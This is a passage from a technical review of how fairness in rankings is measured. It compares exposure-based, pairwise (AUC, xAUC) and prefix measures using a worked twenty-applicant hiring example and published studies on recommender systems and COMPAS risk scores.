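The row with a 30% chance of stopping matches the estimate for Google's first result, and it shows a severe disadvantage instead of a moderate one. Biega and colleagues used a 50% chance of stopping and assumed that nobody looks beyond fifth place. Under that assumption, the protected group would get no attention. In the last row, the disparity reverses direction. Sapiezynski and colleagues found such reversals in real lists from a dating service, where the assumed pattern of attention determined whether more lists favoured Black users or other users.

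Estimates of attention from web search may not apply to hiring. Someone looking for a fact may stop at the first good answer, but someone filling a job might read dozens of résumés. Outside auditors rarely have a company's click data. If they have to assume how attention varies by position, they can at least report results under several assumptions.

Attention may also depend on more than rank. Diaz and colleagues consider readers who are more likely to stop once they have found something relevant, so a person's exposure depends on how relevant the people ranked above them are. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually prominent items draw more attention than their position predicts. Many shopping and streaming sites arrange results in a grid, and *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (2023) stresses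 that auditors need to know how people look through a grid before they can measure exposure in it.

### Whether the relevance scores are right

Measures that compare exposure with relevance also need accurate relevance scores, which usually come from the ranking system itself or from users' clicks. Both can contain the bias that an auditor is looking for. Singh and Joachims note that the women's small disadvantage in their example could arise because 3% of employers are prejudiced. A ranking that matched exposure to these scores would pass the test but would still reproduce the prejudice. Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone equal attention if the scores may be biased and nobody can correct them.

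The fair division of attention also depends on the scale of the scores. If two applicants have ratings of 4 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, the higher-rated one deserves twice as much attention. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same ratings become 3 and 1. The applicants stay in the same order, but the higher-rated one now deserves three times as much.

*The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* simulated how a search engine learns relevance from clicks. The researchers used two artificial datasets and a set of Wikipedia articles, each with 50,000 items. Simulated users' clicks depended on each item's position and true relevance, and a program estimated relevance from those clicks.

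The predicted scores were stable, and items with higher true relevance had higher scores on average. But they were poor guides to individual items. The correlation between true and predicted relevance was only 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27 in the three datasets. The ratio that compares the groups' exposure relative to their relevance barely changed:

| Dataset | Ratio with true relevance | Ratio with predicted relevance |
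|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.942 | 0.953 |
| Artificial, normal distribution | 3.420 | 3.407 |
| Artificial, Pareto distribution | 2.180 | 2.210 |

Errors about individuals can largely cancel out in a group's average, which probably explains why the ratios are so close. This is less reassuring for hiring, because the artificial data gave both groups the same average relevance by design, and the simulated users had no prejudice against either group. If real recruiters click less often on equally good women, the errors will all point in the same direction and averaging will not remove them. The gap between the ratios also grew in some tests where one group was much larger than the other, reaching about 0.1 in either direction, and in some of these the ranking appeared fairer than it was.

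Later work by some of the same researchers does not resolve this. *What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats relevance scores as known, and for a dataset of doctors' reviews it uses scores generated by a language model.

### Comparing whole distributions

Another weakness of equity of attention is that it compares only totals. Balagopalan and colleagues address this with DistFaiR, a family of measures that compares the whole distribution of the attention a person receives over many searches with the distribution of their relevance. One version sorts both sets of values from lowest to highest and averages the gaps between corresponding values.

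When the five equally relevant people take turns in first place over five searches, each deserves an attention share of 0.2 every time but gets 1 once and 0 four times. The totals match, so the measure from *Equity of Attention* is zero. The DistFaiR version is (4 × 0.2 + 0.8) ÷ 5, or 0.32, so the same rotation is still unfair under this measure. Which measure is better depends on what attention is worth to the people being ranked. Long gaps between jobs hurt a freelancer who needs a steady income, but someone who wants one permanent job may gain more from a single turn at the top than from five appearances in the middle.

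DistFaiR also reports the unfairness to the worst-off individual instead of the sum over everyone, which can hide a few badly treated people. For some ways of measuring the distance, Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the worst group's unfairness cannot exceed the worst individual's. On the doctors' reviews, reordering to help the worst-off person reduced that person's unfairness by 70%, compared with 28% for the method of Biega and colleagues. The two methods did equally well on a set of Wikipedia articles. In one artificial dataset, helping individuals raised group unfairness by 36%, which is consistent with the proof as long as group unfairness doesn't exceed the worst individual's.

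The same paper points out that attention can be harmful. A doctor gains nothing from appearing first in a search for bad doctors, but earlier measures would count this as a benefit. When the researchers gave negative searches a negative weight, some rankings turned out less fair than the usual measures had suggested.

### Attention is not selection

The main objection to using exposure in hiring is that applicants want the job, not attention. If an employer interviews the first eight of the twenty applicants, the protected applicants in positions 9 to 14 get no interview, but they still have exposure under the logarithmic weights. If the employer interviews ten people instead, the impact ratio rises from 0.5 to 1, but the exposure ratio stays at 0.73.

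This objection applies more to the logarithmic weights than to exposure itself. If the first eight places have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0, a group's exposure is its selection rate, and the exposure ratio is the impact ratio. If the cut-off varies, the weight of each place can be the share of employers who read that far. In the earlier example, where half of recruiters stop after five names and half after fourteen, the first five places have a weight of 1 and the next nine a weight of 0.5. The exposure ratio is 1.09, which matches the earlier result. Exposure is therefore most useful when employers stop at different points and someone has data on where they stop.

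Yashwant and colleagues cite a further argument for exposure, that recruiters give far more attention to the top-ranked candidates whether or not they hire them. That attention may matter because a recruiter cannot choose someone they never notice, but it does not guarantee selection. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), which deals with monitoring hiring software after its release, measures attention separately from selection. Its example measures include each group's share of attention, its presence in the top k, and its rate of being shortlisted, interviewed or hired. If two equally qualified groups get the same attention but recruiters shortlist one of them less often, the problem lies in what recruiters do after reading the list, and a fairer ranking may not fix it.

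## Comparing pairs of people, 2013 to 2020

An exposure ratio depends on an assumption about how far down a ranking people read. Another family of measures uses only which of two people ranks higher, so it needs no cut-off or weighting of positions.

### Counting pairs

An analyst forms every possible pair of one comparison-group member and one protected-group member, then calculates:

AUC = pairs in which the comparison-group member ranks higher ÷ (n₁ × n₂)

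Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and a tie counts as half a pair. AUC is 1 if the whole comparison group comes first, 0 if the whole protected group comes first, and 0.5 if neither group tends to rank higher. Žliobaitė reports that Calders and colleagues used AUC in 2013 to measure discrimination in predicted amounts, which have no selection rates to compare.

Pairing each of the 8 protected applicants with each of the 12 comparison applicants gives 96 pairs. Each protected applicant ranks below 6 comparison applicants and above the other 6, so AUC is 48 ÷ 96 = 0.5. Like the Mann–Whitney test, AUC therefore shows no disadvantage.

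An analyst can also calculate AUC from the Mann–Whitney total of the protected applicants' positions, which is 84. The total would be 36 if the protected applicants held the first eight places, and it rises by 1 for each pair in which the comparison applicant ranks higher. There are therefore 84 − 36 = 48 such pairs, and dividing by all 96 pairs gives an AUC of 0.5. Žliobaitė's preprint omits this division in its version of the shortcut, which would make the AUC 48. In a list this short, the Mann–Whitney test is significant at the 5% level only if AUC is at least about 0.77 or at most about 0.23.

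### The link to the mean difference

AUC also works for yes/no decisions, if an analyst treats two people with the same outcome as tied. With selection rates r₁ for the protected group and r₂ for the comparison group, there are three kinds of pair to count. The employer selects only the comparison member in a share r₂(1 − r₁) of pairs, which count in full. It selects both in a share r₁r₂ and neither in a share (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), and these count half. Adding them up gives:

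AUC = r₂(1 − r₁) + 0.5 × r₁r₂ + 0.5 × (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (r₂ − r₁)

The expression in the last bracket is the mean difference, d, so AUC = 0.5 + 0.5d. For yes/no decisions, the oldest measure in research on fair classifiers is therefore a rescaled version of AUC, a statistic for rankings.

If the employer interviews the first eight of the twenty applicants, d is 0.25 and AUC is 0.625. AUC for the full ranking was 0.5. The order of the applicants is the same, but the cut-off turns 48 of the 96 pairs into ties, and the comparison applicant was ahead in most of the remaining pairs.

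For a full ranking without ties, AUC equals 0.5 plus the average of the mean difference over every cut-off from 1 to n. In the twenty-applicant list, the mean difference is positive at cut-offs from 1 to 9 and negative from 11 to 19, and the positive and negative values cancel. AUC doesn't require a choice of cut-off because it gives them all equal weight. That suits a list whose readers are equally likely to stop anywhere, but recruiters are much more likely to stop after five names than after fifteen.

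### Pairwise parity

Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, turned this comparison into a condition called pairwise statistical parity. Across pairs of people from different groups, each group's member must be equally likely to rank higher, which means an AUC of 0.5. The condition ignores merit, which Narasimhan and colleagues consider useful when the groups are too different for a fair comparison, or when the raters lacked the expertise to compare candidates across groups.

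With more than two groups, an analyst can calculate each group's share of wins against everyone else. *FairFuse* (Shrestha, Cachel and colleagues, 2022) presents software that shows these shares to a committee as its members' rankings are merged into one. A share of 0.5 means even treatment, and the gap between the highest and lowest shares summarises the whole ranking. The gap is needed because a single group's share can mislead. If three groups of equal size are ranked in three separate blocks, the top group wins all its pairs and the bottom group wins none, but the middle group wins exactly half.

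### Pairs that differ in merit

In 2019 several teams independently proposed versions that take merit into account. Each version uses only pairs in which one person is suitable and the other is not, and measures pairwise accuracy, the share of those pairs in which the suitable person ranks higher. The versions differ in which groups the two people come from.

The table applies them to the twenty applicants, assuming as before that those in positions 1 to 4, 7 to 10, 15 and 16 would do the job well. The last two columns show how often each group's members rank higher in the pairs counted.

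| Version | Pairs counted | Closest measure for yes/no decisions | Protected | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise parity | any member of one group with any member of the other | statistical parity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cross-group accuracy | a group's suitable members with the other group's unsuitable ones | equalised odds | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Within-group accuracy | a group's suitable members with its own unsuitable ones | equal accuracy in each group | 1 | 0.89 |
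| Marginal accuracy | a group's suitable members with all unsuitable people | equal opportunity | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Allowing for merit does not reveal that the protected group is absent from the top of the ranking. The only gap between the groups is in within-group accuracy, and it seems to favour the protected group. The software sorted that group perfectly, but in the comparison group it put two unsuitable applicants ahead of two suitable ones. An employer who interviewed the first six applicants would still miss all four suitable applicants from the protected group.

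If an analyst knows the true order of all the people ranked, and not just which of them are suitable, the order of every pair can be marked right or wrong. *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) describes error measures by Kuhlman and colleagues that count the pairs a ranking puts in the wrong order. One counts how often members of one group are wrongly ranked above members of another, and a second counts how often members of a group are wrongly ranked above anyone.

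### A live experiment

In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) applied pairwise accuracy to a large recommendation system in use at Google. They counted an item as suitable if the user clicked on it. To avoid rewarding clickbait, they compared only items that held users' interest to a similar degree after the click.

They use three items from group A and three from group B to show why cross-group and within-group accuracy need separate figures. Suppose the order is A, A, B, A, B, B and a user clicks the third A. That item is above two of the five others, so accuracy is 2/5. If the order is A, A, A, B, B, B and the user clicks the first B, accuracy is also 2/5. But the clicked item is above two of the three items from the other group in the first case and none of them in the second.

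To separate users' preferences from the effect of position, the researchers picked two relevant items at random for a small percentage of requests and showed them in second and third place, in random order. When a user clicked one of the two, the researchers checked whether the system would have ranked it above the other.

They studied a group that made up about 0.2% of all items, without naming it, and published ratios of accuracies instead of the accuracies themselves:

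| Pairs | Advantage of other items, original system | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Within a group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Across groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |

The researchers retrained the system with a penalty for any correlation between its success at predicting clicks and the clicked item's group. This nearly closed the cross-group gap, partly because accuracy for the other items fell. In most live tests, users' overall engagement did not change. The remaining within-group gap may not be a problem, since it disappeared when they removed pairs of very similar items from the comparison.

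This is unusually good evidence because the pairs were random and the users were real, but it covers only the ranking stage. An earlier stage selects the relevant items, and the researchers had to assume that selection was fair.

Beutel and colleagues also proved that calibration does not guarantee pairwise fairness. Suppose users click on 60% of one group's items and 50% of the other's, and a system scores every item at its group's average. The scores are calibrated within each group, but every item in the first group ranks above every item in the second, whatever the user wants. The original Google system ranked each group higher about as often as users clicked on it. The retrained system ranked the small group's items higher more often than users clicked on them.

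### Cross-group errors in risk scores

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed cross-group accuracy for risk scores under the name xAUC. For groups a and b:

xAUC(a, b) = chance that a random suitable member of a scores above a random unsuitable member of b

The xAUC disparity is xAUC(a, b) − xAUC(b, a). Kallus and Zhou tested it on the COMPAS data, using a score they trained themselves. Northpointe had defended COMPAS partly by arguing that its scores were about equally accurate within each group. The new score was also about equally accurate by that standard, with a within-group AUC of 0.74 for black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants.

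The cross-group figures were much further apart. When a black defendant who had not reoffended was paired with a white defendant who had committed a violent offence, the one who had not reoffended received the safer score 60% of the time. With the races swapped, the figure was 81%. The standard errors were about two percentage points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Kallus and Zhou then compared each group's members with everyone who had the opposite outcome, to locate the errors. The racial gap was 8 percentage points for people who had not reoffended and 12 or 13 for people who had. More of the disparity therefore came from white reoffenders with low risk scores than from black non-reoffenders with high ones. Fifteen white reoffenders had lower risk scores than nearly all the black defendants who did not reoffend.

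The disparity can come from differences in the groups' average scores or in the spread of their scores. If scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a group is at a disadvantage whenever the average scores of its suitable and unsuitable members add up to less than the other group's. Kallus and Zhou point out that calling the disparity unfair assumes that innocent people in both groups should face the same risk of misranking, even when the groups' base rates of offending differ.

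Stretching one group's scores can remove the gap. In the COMPAS data, this brought the two figures to 0.72 each and lowered overall accuracy only from 0.74 to 0.73. But people with the same original score would then get different final scores because of their race, which raises the problem of direct discrimination again. Kallus and Zhou recommend xAUC for diagnosing a model but are doubtful about adjusting scores to equalise it.

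### Which accuracies to equalise

Narasimhan and colleagues put these versions into one framework, a table of accuracies for every combination of groups. In their example, a model ranks restaurants for students who want cheap food. It ranks a cheap French restaurant above an expensive Mexican one in 68% of pairs, but a cheap Mexican restaurant above an expensive French one in only 61%.

Pairwise equal opportunity requires all the entries in the table to be equal. It has no separate version for equalised odds, because placing a good candidate above a bad one is both a correct acceptance and a correct rejection. Analysts can relax the condition by using only the average for each group, or only some of the pairs. For instance, if sports fans rate sports videos and cooks rate cooking videos, the ratings may be reliable for comparisons within each subject but not between subjects.

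The researchers trained ranking models with and without such conditions. In the table below, accuracy is the share of all relevant pairs that a model puts in the right order, and the gap is the difference between the two cross-group accuracies, or its equivalent for a continuous characteristic.

| Task | Protected characteristic | Accuracy before | Gap before | Accuracy after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
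| Artificial data | group membership | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Finding toxic comments | mention of the word "gay" | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Finding experts on a topic | sex | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Finding high-crime communities | percentage of black residents | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

Correcting the models lowered accuracy by 0 to 12 percentage points. In the search for experts, the original model treated sex as a strong sign of expertise and often placed women above men. Its accuracy was barely better than chance, so correcting it could not lower accuracy much.

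### Equal areas and unequal tops

In *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020) explained why AUCs can be equal despite a large gap at the top of the ranking. The AUC is the area under a ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off. Two continuous curves with equal areas must cross somewhere, but the areas do not determine where.

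In one example, creditworthy people from two groups are equally likely to score above someone who would default. A cautious bank that lends only to people with scores above 0.85 rejects 30% of the creditworthy applicants in one group and 60% in the other. The two rejection rates are equal only at a threshold of 0.72, where the bank would accept about a quarter of the people who would default.

The same thing happens in the twenty-applicant list. The two cross-group accuracies are equal, but the first six places include four of the six suitable applicants from the comparison group and none of the four from the protected group. The protected group's true positive rate does not exceed the comparison group's until the ninth place.

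Vogel and colleagues' remedy is to compare the curves at chosen points. If a cut-off admits an eighth of one group's suitable members, for example, it must also admit an eighth of the other group's. The shares of unsuitable members admitted must match too. This amounts to equalised odds at those cut-offs. They proved that if the scores are spread smoothly enough, meeting the condition at a few closely spaced points also limits the gap between the curves from one point to the next.

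They tested this on census records, ranking people by whether they earned more than $50,000. Without any condition, men below that income ranked above women who exceeded it much more often than the reverse. Equalising the cross-group AUCs removed the overall gap but created a small bias against men at the top of the ranking. Conditions at one eighth and one quarter made the groups' scores match almost perfectly throughout that range but made the ranking noticeably less accurate.

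Another remedy is to leave out people whose scores nobody will look at. *FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calculates xAUC only among people in a chosen top share of the scores. In the paper's example, a disease affects 3% of patients, and doctors might look only at the 10% with the highest risk. Doctors can choose a share like this more easily than a false positive rate.

This approach detects a problem among the first ten of the twenty applicants. Four suitable protected applicants and two unsuitable comparison applicants make eight pairs, and the protected applicant ranks lower in all of them. But the measure is undefined for the first five places, because the protected group is completely excluded from them and there are no cross-group pairs to compare. Both remedies also require someone to decide which part of the list matters, a choice that comparing pairs had seemed to avoid.

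### Near-equal scores, ties and age

A later paper, *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (2023), compares only marginal pairs, people whom the system scored almost equally, because a mistake between two distant scores may reveal little about how the system treats similar people. The paper presents its measure as the ranking version of calibration, and Beutel and colleagues' measure as the ranking version of equal error rates, so choosing between them involves the same conflict as the COMPAS dispute.

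*A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026), an unpublished draft, extends pairwise parity to rankings in which several people share a place. Its program searches for the ranking closest to the original that satisfies parity.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, addresses the problem of legitimate qualifications with a test that compares the whole order and needs no record of who turned out to be suitable. The test removes the part of both the ranking and the protected characteristic that the qualifications can predict, then checks whether what remains of the two is still related. Like regression, it requires someone to judge which qualifications are legitimate.

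Age poses a different difficulty, because most measures require an analyst to divide people into groups. Yang and Stoyanovich, for example, had to analyse the German bank customers twice, once with a dividing line at 25 and once at 35. Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, avoid this by comparing every pair of people of different ages:

continuous pairwise parity = 1 − |pairs with the older person higher − pairs with the younger person higher| ÷ all pairs

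A value of 1 means that neither older nor younger people tend to rank higher. When there are only two groups, this is the same condition as pairwise parity, so the twenty-applicant list again gets a perfect result. The scale is less helpful with two groups because same-group pairs still count in the denominator. Even if all twelve comparison applicants came first, the value would be 0.49 instead of 0.

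The measure can also miss discrimination that does not run in one direction. An employer who prefers people in their thirties to everyone younger or older could get a value of 1 if the disadvantages to the younger and older groups balanced.

Ferrara and colleagues' program corrects a ranking by swapping neighbours until the measure reaches a chosen level, and they prove that no other method can do it with fewer swaps. The basic version treats all swaps that move the measure towards that level as equally good, so it could make many of its changes near the bottom of the list, among people no employer will read about.

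## Whether the ranking measures agree, 2020 to 2026

The prefix, exposure and pairwise measures give conflicting results for the twenty-applicant list. With cut-offs every five places, rND is 0.50, halfway to its worst value. The exposure ratio is 0.73, and the list fails the corrected FA\*IR test, but it satisfies pairwise parity perfectly. From 2020, several researchers compared the measures, some by applying them to real systems and others by proving how the formulas behave.

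### When the measures must agree

Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021), in *Measuring Group Advantage*, proved that the choice of measure hardly matters if the chance that a member of the protected group holds a given place changes in only one direction from the top of the ranking to the bottom. If the group is at a disadvantage, this chance is lowest in first place and never decreases further down the ranking.

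Under that assumption, rND, rKL, rRD, the difference in exposure and pairwise parity all reach their fairest value when the chance is equal at every place. The prefix and exposure measures also rise and fall together, so a program that improves one improves the others. Skew is an exception. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the protected group's share of a prefix to its share of the whole list. Skew is negative when the group is under-represented, so a program that minimised it would keep protected people out of the top places.

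The twenty-applicant list, with its three solid blocks, does not follow the simple pattern. The proof would not apply to software that regularly produced such lists.

Kuhlman and colleagues also designed a test of whether a set of rankings fits the assumption. They tried it on about 90 experts' weekly rankings of ten American football quarterbacks, treating players from one of the league's two conferences as the protected group. The rankings fitted the assumption in ten of the fifteen weeks. That share probably overstates how often the assumption holds, because the test counts any result that is not statistically significant as a fit. An employer with a single list cannot use the test, because the test needs many rankings to estimate the chance at each place.

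### Agreement on real systems

Raj and Ekstrand compared the measures on book recommendations from the website Goodreads and on entries to the TREC competition, in which research teams ranked scholarly articles.

| Task | Systems | Requests | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending books | 4 | 5,000 | women and men as authors |
| Reordering articles, 2019 | 14 | 500 | authors from more and less developed economies |
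| Reordering articles, 2020 | 23 | 195 | the same |
| Searching for articles, 2020 | 5 | 189 | the same |

They tested Singh and Joachims' exposure ratios, equity of attention, the expected-exposure measures, and two versions of attention-weighted rank fairness, each with a different target. They also turned FA\*IR into a score by averaging, over all prefixes, the chance of seeing no more protected people than the prefix contains. They could test pairwise accuracy only on the books, because they did not have the competition entrants' full rankings.

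Raj and Ekstrand used each measure to order the systems from fairest to least fair. They compared these orders with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They found no clear consensus, and measures that agreed in one experiment often disagreed in another. Expected exposure loss and attention-weighted rank fairness with a target of equal shares agreed most consistently, with a correlation that was positive in all four experiments and fairly high in three.

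Even that agreement is weak evidence that the two measures are interchangeable. Four systems form only six pairs, so one close result can change tau considerably. About ten measures form about 45 pairs, and even if their orderings of the systems were unrelated, about two of those pairs would have a positive correlation in all four experiments by chance. In a later version of the study, which covered three tasks, the steadiest pair was instead attention-weighted rank fairness and the FA\*IR score (Raj and Ekstrand, 2022, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results*).

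Some of the disagreement is to be expected, because only some of the measures take account of relevance. A system can therefore do well on one measure and badly on another without either being wrong.

Turning a test into a score can also change its meaning. The twenty-applicant list fails the FA\*IR test, but its averaged FA\*IR score is 0.55, not far below the average of about 0.62 for random orders of the same people. The later prefixes contain enough protected applicants to raise the average, which hides the shortage at the top that the test detects.

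### Settings and missing labels

In the slides for the later version, Raj and Ekstrand describe how the results changed with the settings:

- **List length.** It made no difference in the article tasks, but elsewhere it affected the ratio measures and the FA\*IR score.
- **Type of position weights.** Expected exposure loss and the ratio based on clicks were highly sensitive to it.
- **Chance that a reader stops.** Almost all the measures were sensitive to this, and the click ratio was extremely so.

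An auditor who reports a value without these settings has therefore left out part of the result.

The researchers dropped the prefix measures because group labels were missing. With a cut-off every ten places, a list with fewer than ten people of known group has no usable cut-off, so it gets a perfect score. The formula also divides by the score of the most unfair order possible, which nobody can calculate without knowing everyone's group.

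For most other measures, an analyst can leave unlabelled people out of the group averages or treat them as a separate group. Either choice can greatly affect the result for a short list. For example, if the first of the twenty applicants had not stated their sex or ethnicity, keeping their position but leaving them out of the comparison group's average would raise the exposure ratio from 0.73 to 0.85, which is above four-fifths.

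Ratios also become infinite or undefined when the group in the denominator gets no exposure or has no relevant members, so Raj and Ekstrand replaced them with logarithms of smoothed ratios. For a single ranking, they recommend attention-weighted rank fairness because it is flexible about groups and attention patterns. This flexibility is useful in practice, but a flexible measure can still produce values that are hard to interpret.

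### Thirteen properties

Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, listed thirteen properties that a measure might need and checked eleven measures against them, using proofs and artificial lists. They distinguished software that ranks a whole pool, such as everyone who applied for a job, from software that retrieves a small part of a much larger pool and ranks only that part, as a search engine does.

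The results depend on whether the calculation includes people left off the list. In the earlier example, a keyword filter removed twelve protected applicants. Dividing each group's attention by its size in the full pool lowers the exposure ratio from 0.73 to 0.29, because those twelve people get no attention. Schumacher and colleagues treat pairwise parity as inapplicable here, since people outside the list have no position. An analyst could count them as tied for last place, which would raise AUC from 0.5 to 0.8, but would need to know who they are.

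The table gives the properties in plain words. Many of them assume that everyone is equally relevant, so merit cannot justify a gap between the groups. "Exposure" covers six measures: the difference and the ratio of exposure, of exposure relative to relevance, and of clicks relative to relevance.

| Property | Setting | Prefix measures | Attention-weighted rank fairness | Exposure | Pairwise parity |
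|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value shows which group is worse off | both | no | no | yes | yes |
| Value has fixed limits | both | yes | yes | exposure difference only | yes |
| Value moves in the protected group's favour when a protected person changes places with a higher-ranked, no better qualified comparison person | both | no | no | yes | yes |
| Swaps near the top count more | both | no | no | yes | no |
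| Value reflects whether better-qualified members of a group rank above its other members | both | not applicable | not applicable | click measures only | not applicable |
| Rescaling or shifting the relevance scores changes nothing | both | not applicable | not applicable | no | not applicable |
| Random orders average out as fair | whole pool | no | no | differences only | yes |
| Extreme values are the same at every list length | whole pool | no | no | no | yes |
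| Extreme values are the same for every group size | whole pool | no | no | no | yes |
| Total disadvantage counts equally for either group | whole pool | no | no | no | yes |
| In short lists, one protected person at the top outweighs several at the bottom | retrieved part | no | no | yes | not applicable |
| In long lists, many at the bottom outweigh one at the top | retrieved part | no | no | yes | not applicable |
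| Adding a comparison person at the bottom makes the value worse for the protected group | retrieved part | no | no | yes | not applicable |

The prefix measures and attention-weighted rank fairness have only one of these properties, fixed limits. They measure distance from a target but not its direction, so helping a protected person can make the value worse. With cut-offs every ten places, the twenty-applicant list has an rND of 0. If the comparison applicant in sixth place swapped places with the protected applicant in eleventh, rND would rise to 0.25, even though the first six places would no longer exclude the protected group.

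Swaps that do not cross a cut-off also leave prefix measures unchanged. With cut-offs every five places, swapping the sixth and seventh applicants leaves rND at 0.50 but changes the FA\*IR result.

Pairwise parity has all four whole-pool properties. In the version that Schumacher and colleagues use, it runs from −1, when the whole protected group is ranked last, to 1, when it is ranked first, regardless of list length or group sizes. Its scale is the most consistent of the measures, but it gives no extra weight to the top of the list, so it is the one measure that shows no problem with the twenty-applicant list.

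Exposure measures have all three properties for retrieved lists. One protected person in first place gets slightly more attention than two at the bottom combined in a list of four, but less than three at the bottom combined in a list of six. These results depend on the logarithmic weights. If half of the remaining readers stopped after each name, the person in first place would get more attention than the bottom half of any list, and the measures would lose the property for long lists.

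The exposure measures that use relevance are also sensitive to how relevance is scored. Schumacher and colleagues ranked Wikipedia articles by their recorded relevance scores, with articles about North America as the protected group and articles about another continent as the comparison group. Adding the same amount to every score left the order unchanged, but for two of the five topics shown it reversed which group appeared to be at a disadvantage. Multiplying every score by the same number changes only one of the four measures that use relevance.

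### The same disadvantage on different lists

An exposure ratio has no fixed worst value. Suppose that 40% of applicants are protected, as in the twenty-applicant list, and that all of them rank below everyone else. With logarithmic weights, the ratio is:

| Number of applicants | Exposure ratio when the protected group comes last |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.69 |
| 2,000 | 0.79 |

In all three lists, every member of the disadvantaged group ranks below everyone else, but the ratio approaches 1 as the lists get longer because logarithmic weights fall slowly. The twenty-applicant list's ratio of 0.73 is about three fifths of the way from equality to the worst possible value for twenty people. No order of 2,000 people with the same group proportions could produce a ratio that low.

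Group size has a similar effect. Kuhlman and colleagues put a protected group of 20% at the bottom of artificial rankings and scaled each measure from 0 (fair) to 1 (most unfair). Pairwise parity gave 1, but rND, rKL and exposure gave only about 0.5. Schumacher and colleagues also found that disadvantaging a very small minority can leave most measures close to their fairest value.

The next table shows the effect for 100 applicants, ten of whom are protected. It uses logarithmic weights and, for rND, cut-offs every five places.

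| Measure | Value for equality | Twenty-applicant list | Ten of 100 protected, all last | Ten of 100 protected, all first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rND | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Gap between share of attention and share of pool | 0 | 7.2 points | 2.8 points | 11.7 points |
| Exposure ratio | 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 2.49 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Under rND, a ranking that puts the whole minority last scores as fairer than the twenty-applicant list, in which half of the comparison group ranks below every protected applicant. This happens because a group that makes up 10% of the pool can fall short of its share of a prefix by at most 10 percentage points but can exceed it by up to 90. The formula divides by the largest possible total, which occurs when the minority comes first, so even excluding the minority entirely from the top 90 places produces a modest value.

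Attention-weighted rank fairness has the same weakness. The ten applicants at the bottom still receive 7.2% of the attention under logarithmic weights, against a target of 10%. Schumacher and colleagues use a version that subtracts the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the actual and target shares from 1. This divergence is related to the one in rKL. Their version would give this list a score of 0.999, where 1 is perfect.

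Kuhlman and colleagues suggest, as a partial justification, that a large group is more likely to have an advantage by chance. This is true of the top few places. A random order would leave all ten protected applicants out of the first ten places about a third of the time, but would put all ten in the last ten places only once in about 17 trillion tries. A significance test on the whole order would therefore detect the second case, even though rND does not treat it as severe.

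Kuhlman and colleagues recommend pairwise parity for measuring bias, as opposed to minimising it, especially when the protected group is a minority. This is good advice if the whole order matters, but if readers look only at the top, an analyst also needs a measure for the first few places.

### Why failing a property need not disqualify a measure

Some of the thirteen properties conflict with legitimate uses. A program that reduces unfairness needs a value that is lowest, or highest, when the ranking is fair. A measure that shows which group is worse off has its fair value in the middle of the scale, so a program that kept raising the value would put the protected group first. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of the prefix measures chose unsigned distances for this reason.

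Making a measure unsigned also causes it to fail several properties. Its score cannot improve with every swap that helps the protected group, because some swaps take the group past its target. Random orders also cannot score as perfectly fair on average, because deviations in both directions count as unfairness. Counting the properties a measure satisfies would therefore penalise it repeatedly for the same choice.

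Removing the absolute value from rND would show the direction of the gap, but a surplus at one cut-off would offset a shortage at another. This would reduce the size of the result from 0.50 to 0.33 for the twenty-applicant list with cut-offs every five places. Someone interested only in the first five names would have no reason to prefer the lower figure.

Which properties a measure needs also depends on the decision. If an employer interviews the first eight people on the same day, weighting the top positions more heavily would only add irrelevant differences. A common scale across list lengths matters to a regulator comparing many vendors, but not to an employer comparing two ways of ranking the same applicants.

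An analyst can also repair some failures by dividing the difference in exposure by the largest difference possible in the same direction. Every list then has the same extremes, much as with the normalised difference for yes/no decisions. The result is 0.59 (0.106 ÷ 0.181) for the twenty applicants and 1 for the minority at the bottom of the list of 100. The repaired measure still gives more weight to the top of the list, and none of the eleven measures combined that with the same extremes for every list. But random orders would no longer average exactly zero when the groups differ in size, and the result would still depend on the assumed pattern of attention.

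### Results for recommended items

In the doctoral thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2025) examined a wider range of measures for software that suggests films, songs, news or jobs. Its papers concern fairness to recommended items and to the users who receive them, not to applicants whom an employer ranks. Rampisela argues that researchers often propose such measures without establishing which recommendations would score best or worst, or whether the formula always gives a value.

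Some measures for individual items are undefined in certain cases, for instance because they divide by zero. Others have a theoretical best or worst value that no actual set of recommendations can reach. For example, a measure might reach its best value only when every film gets equal exposure, which is impossible if a site has more films than places to show them. A reader who compares the site's score with that value will overestimate how much fairer its recommendations could have been.

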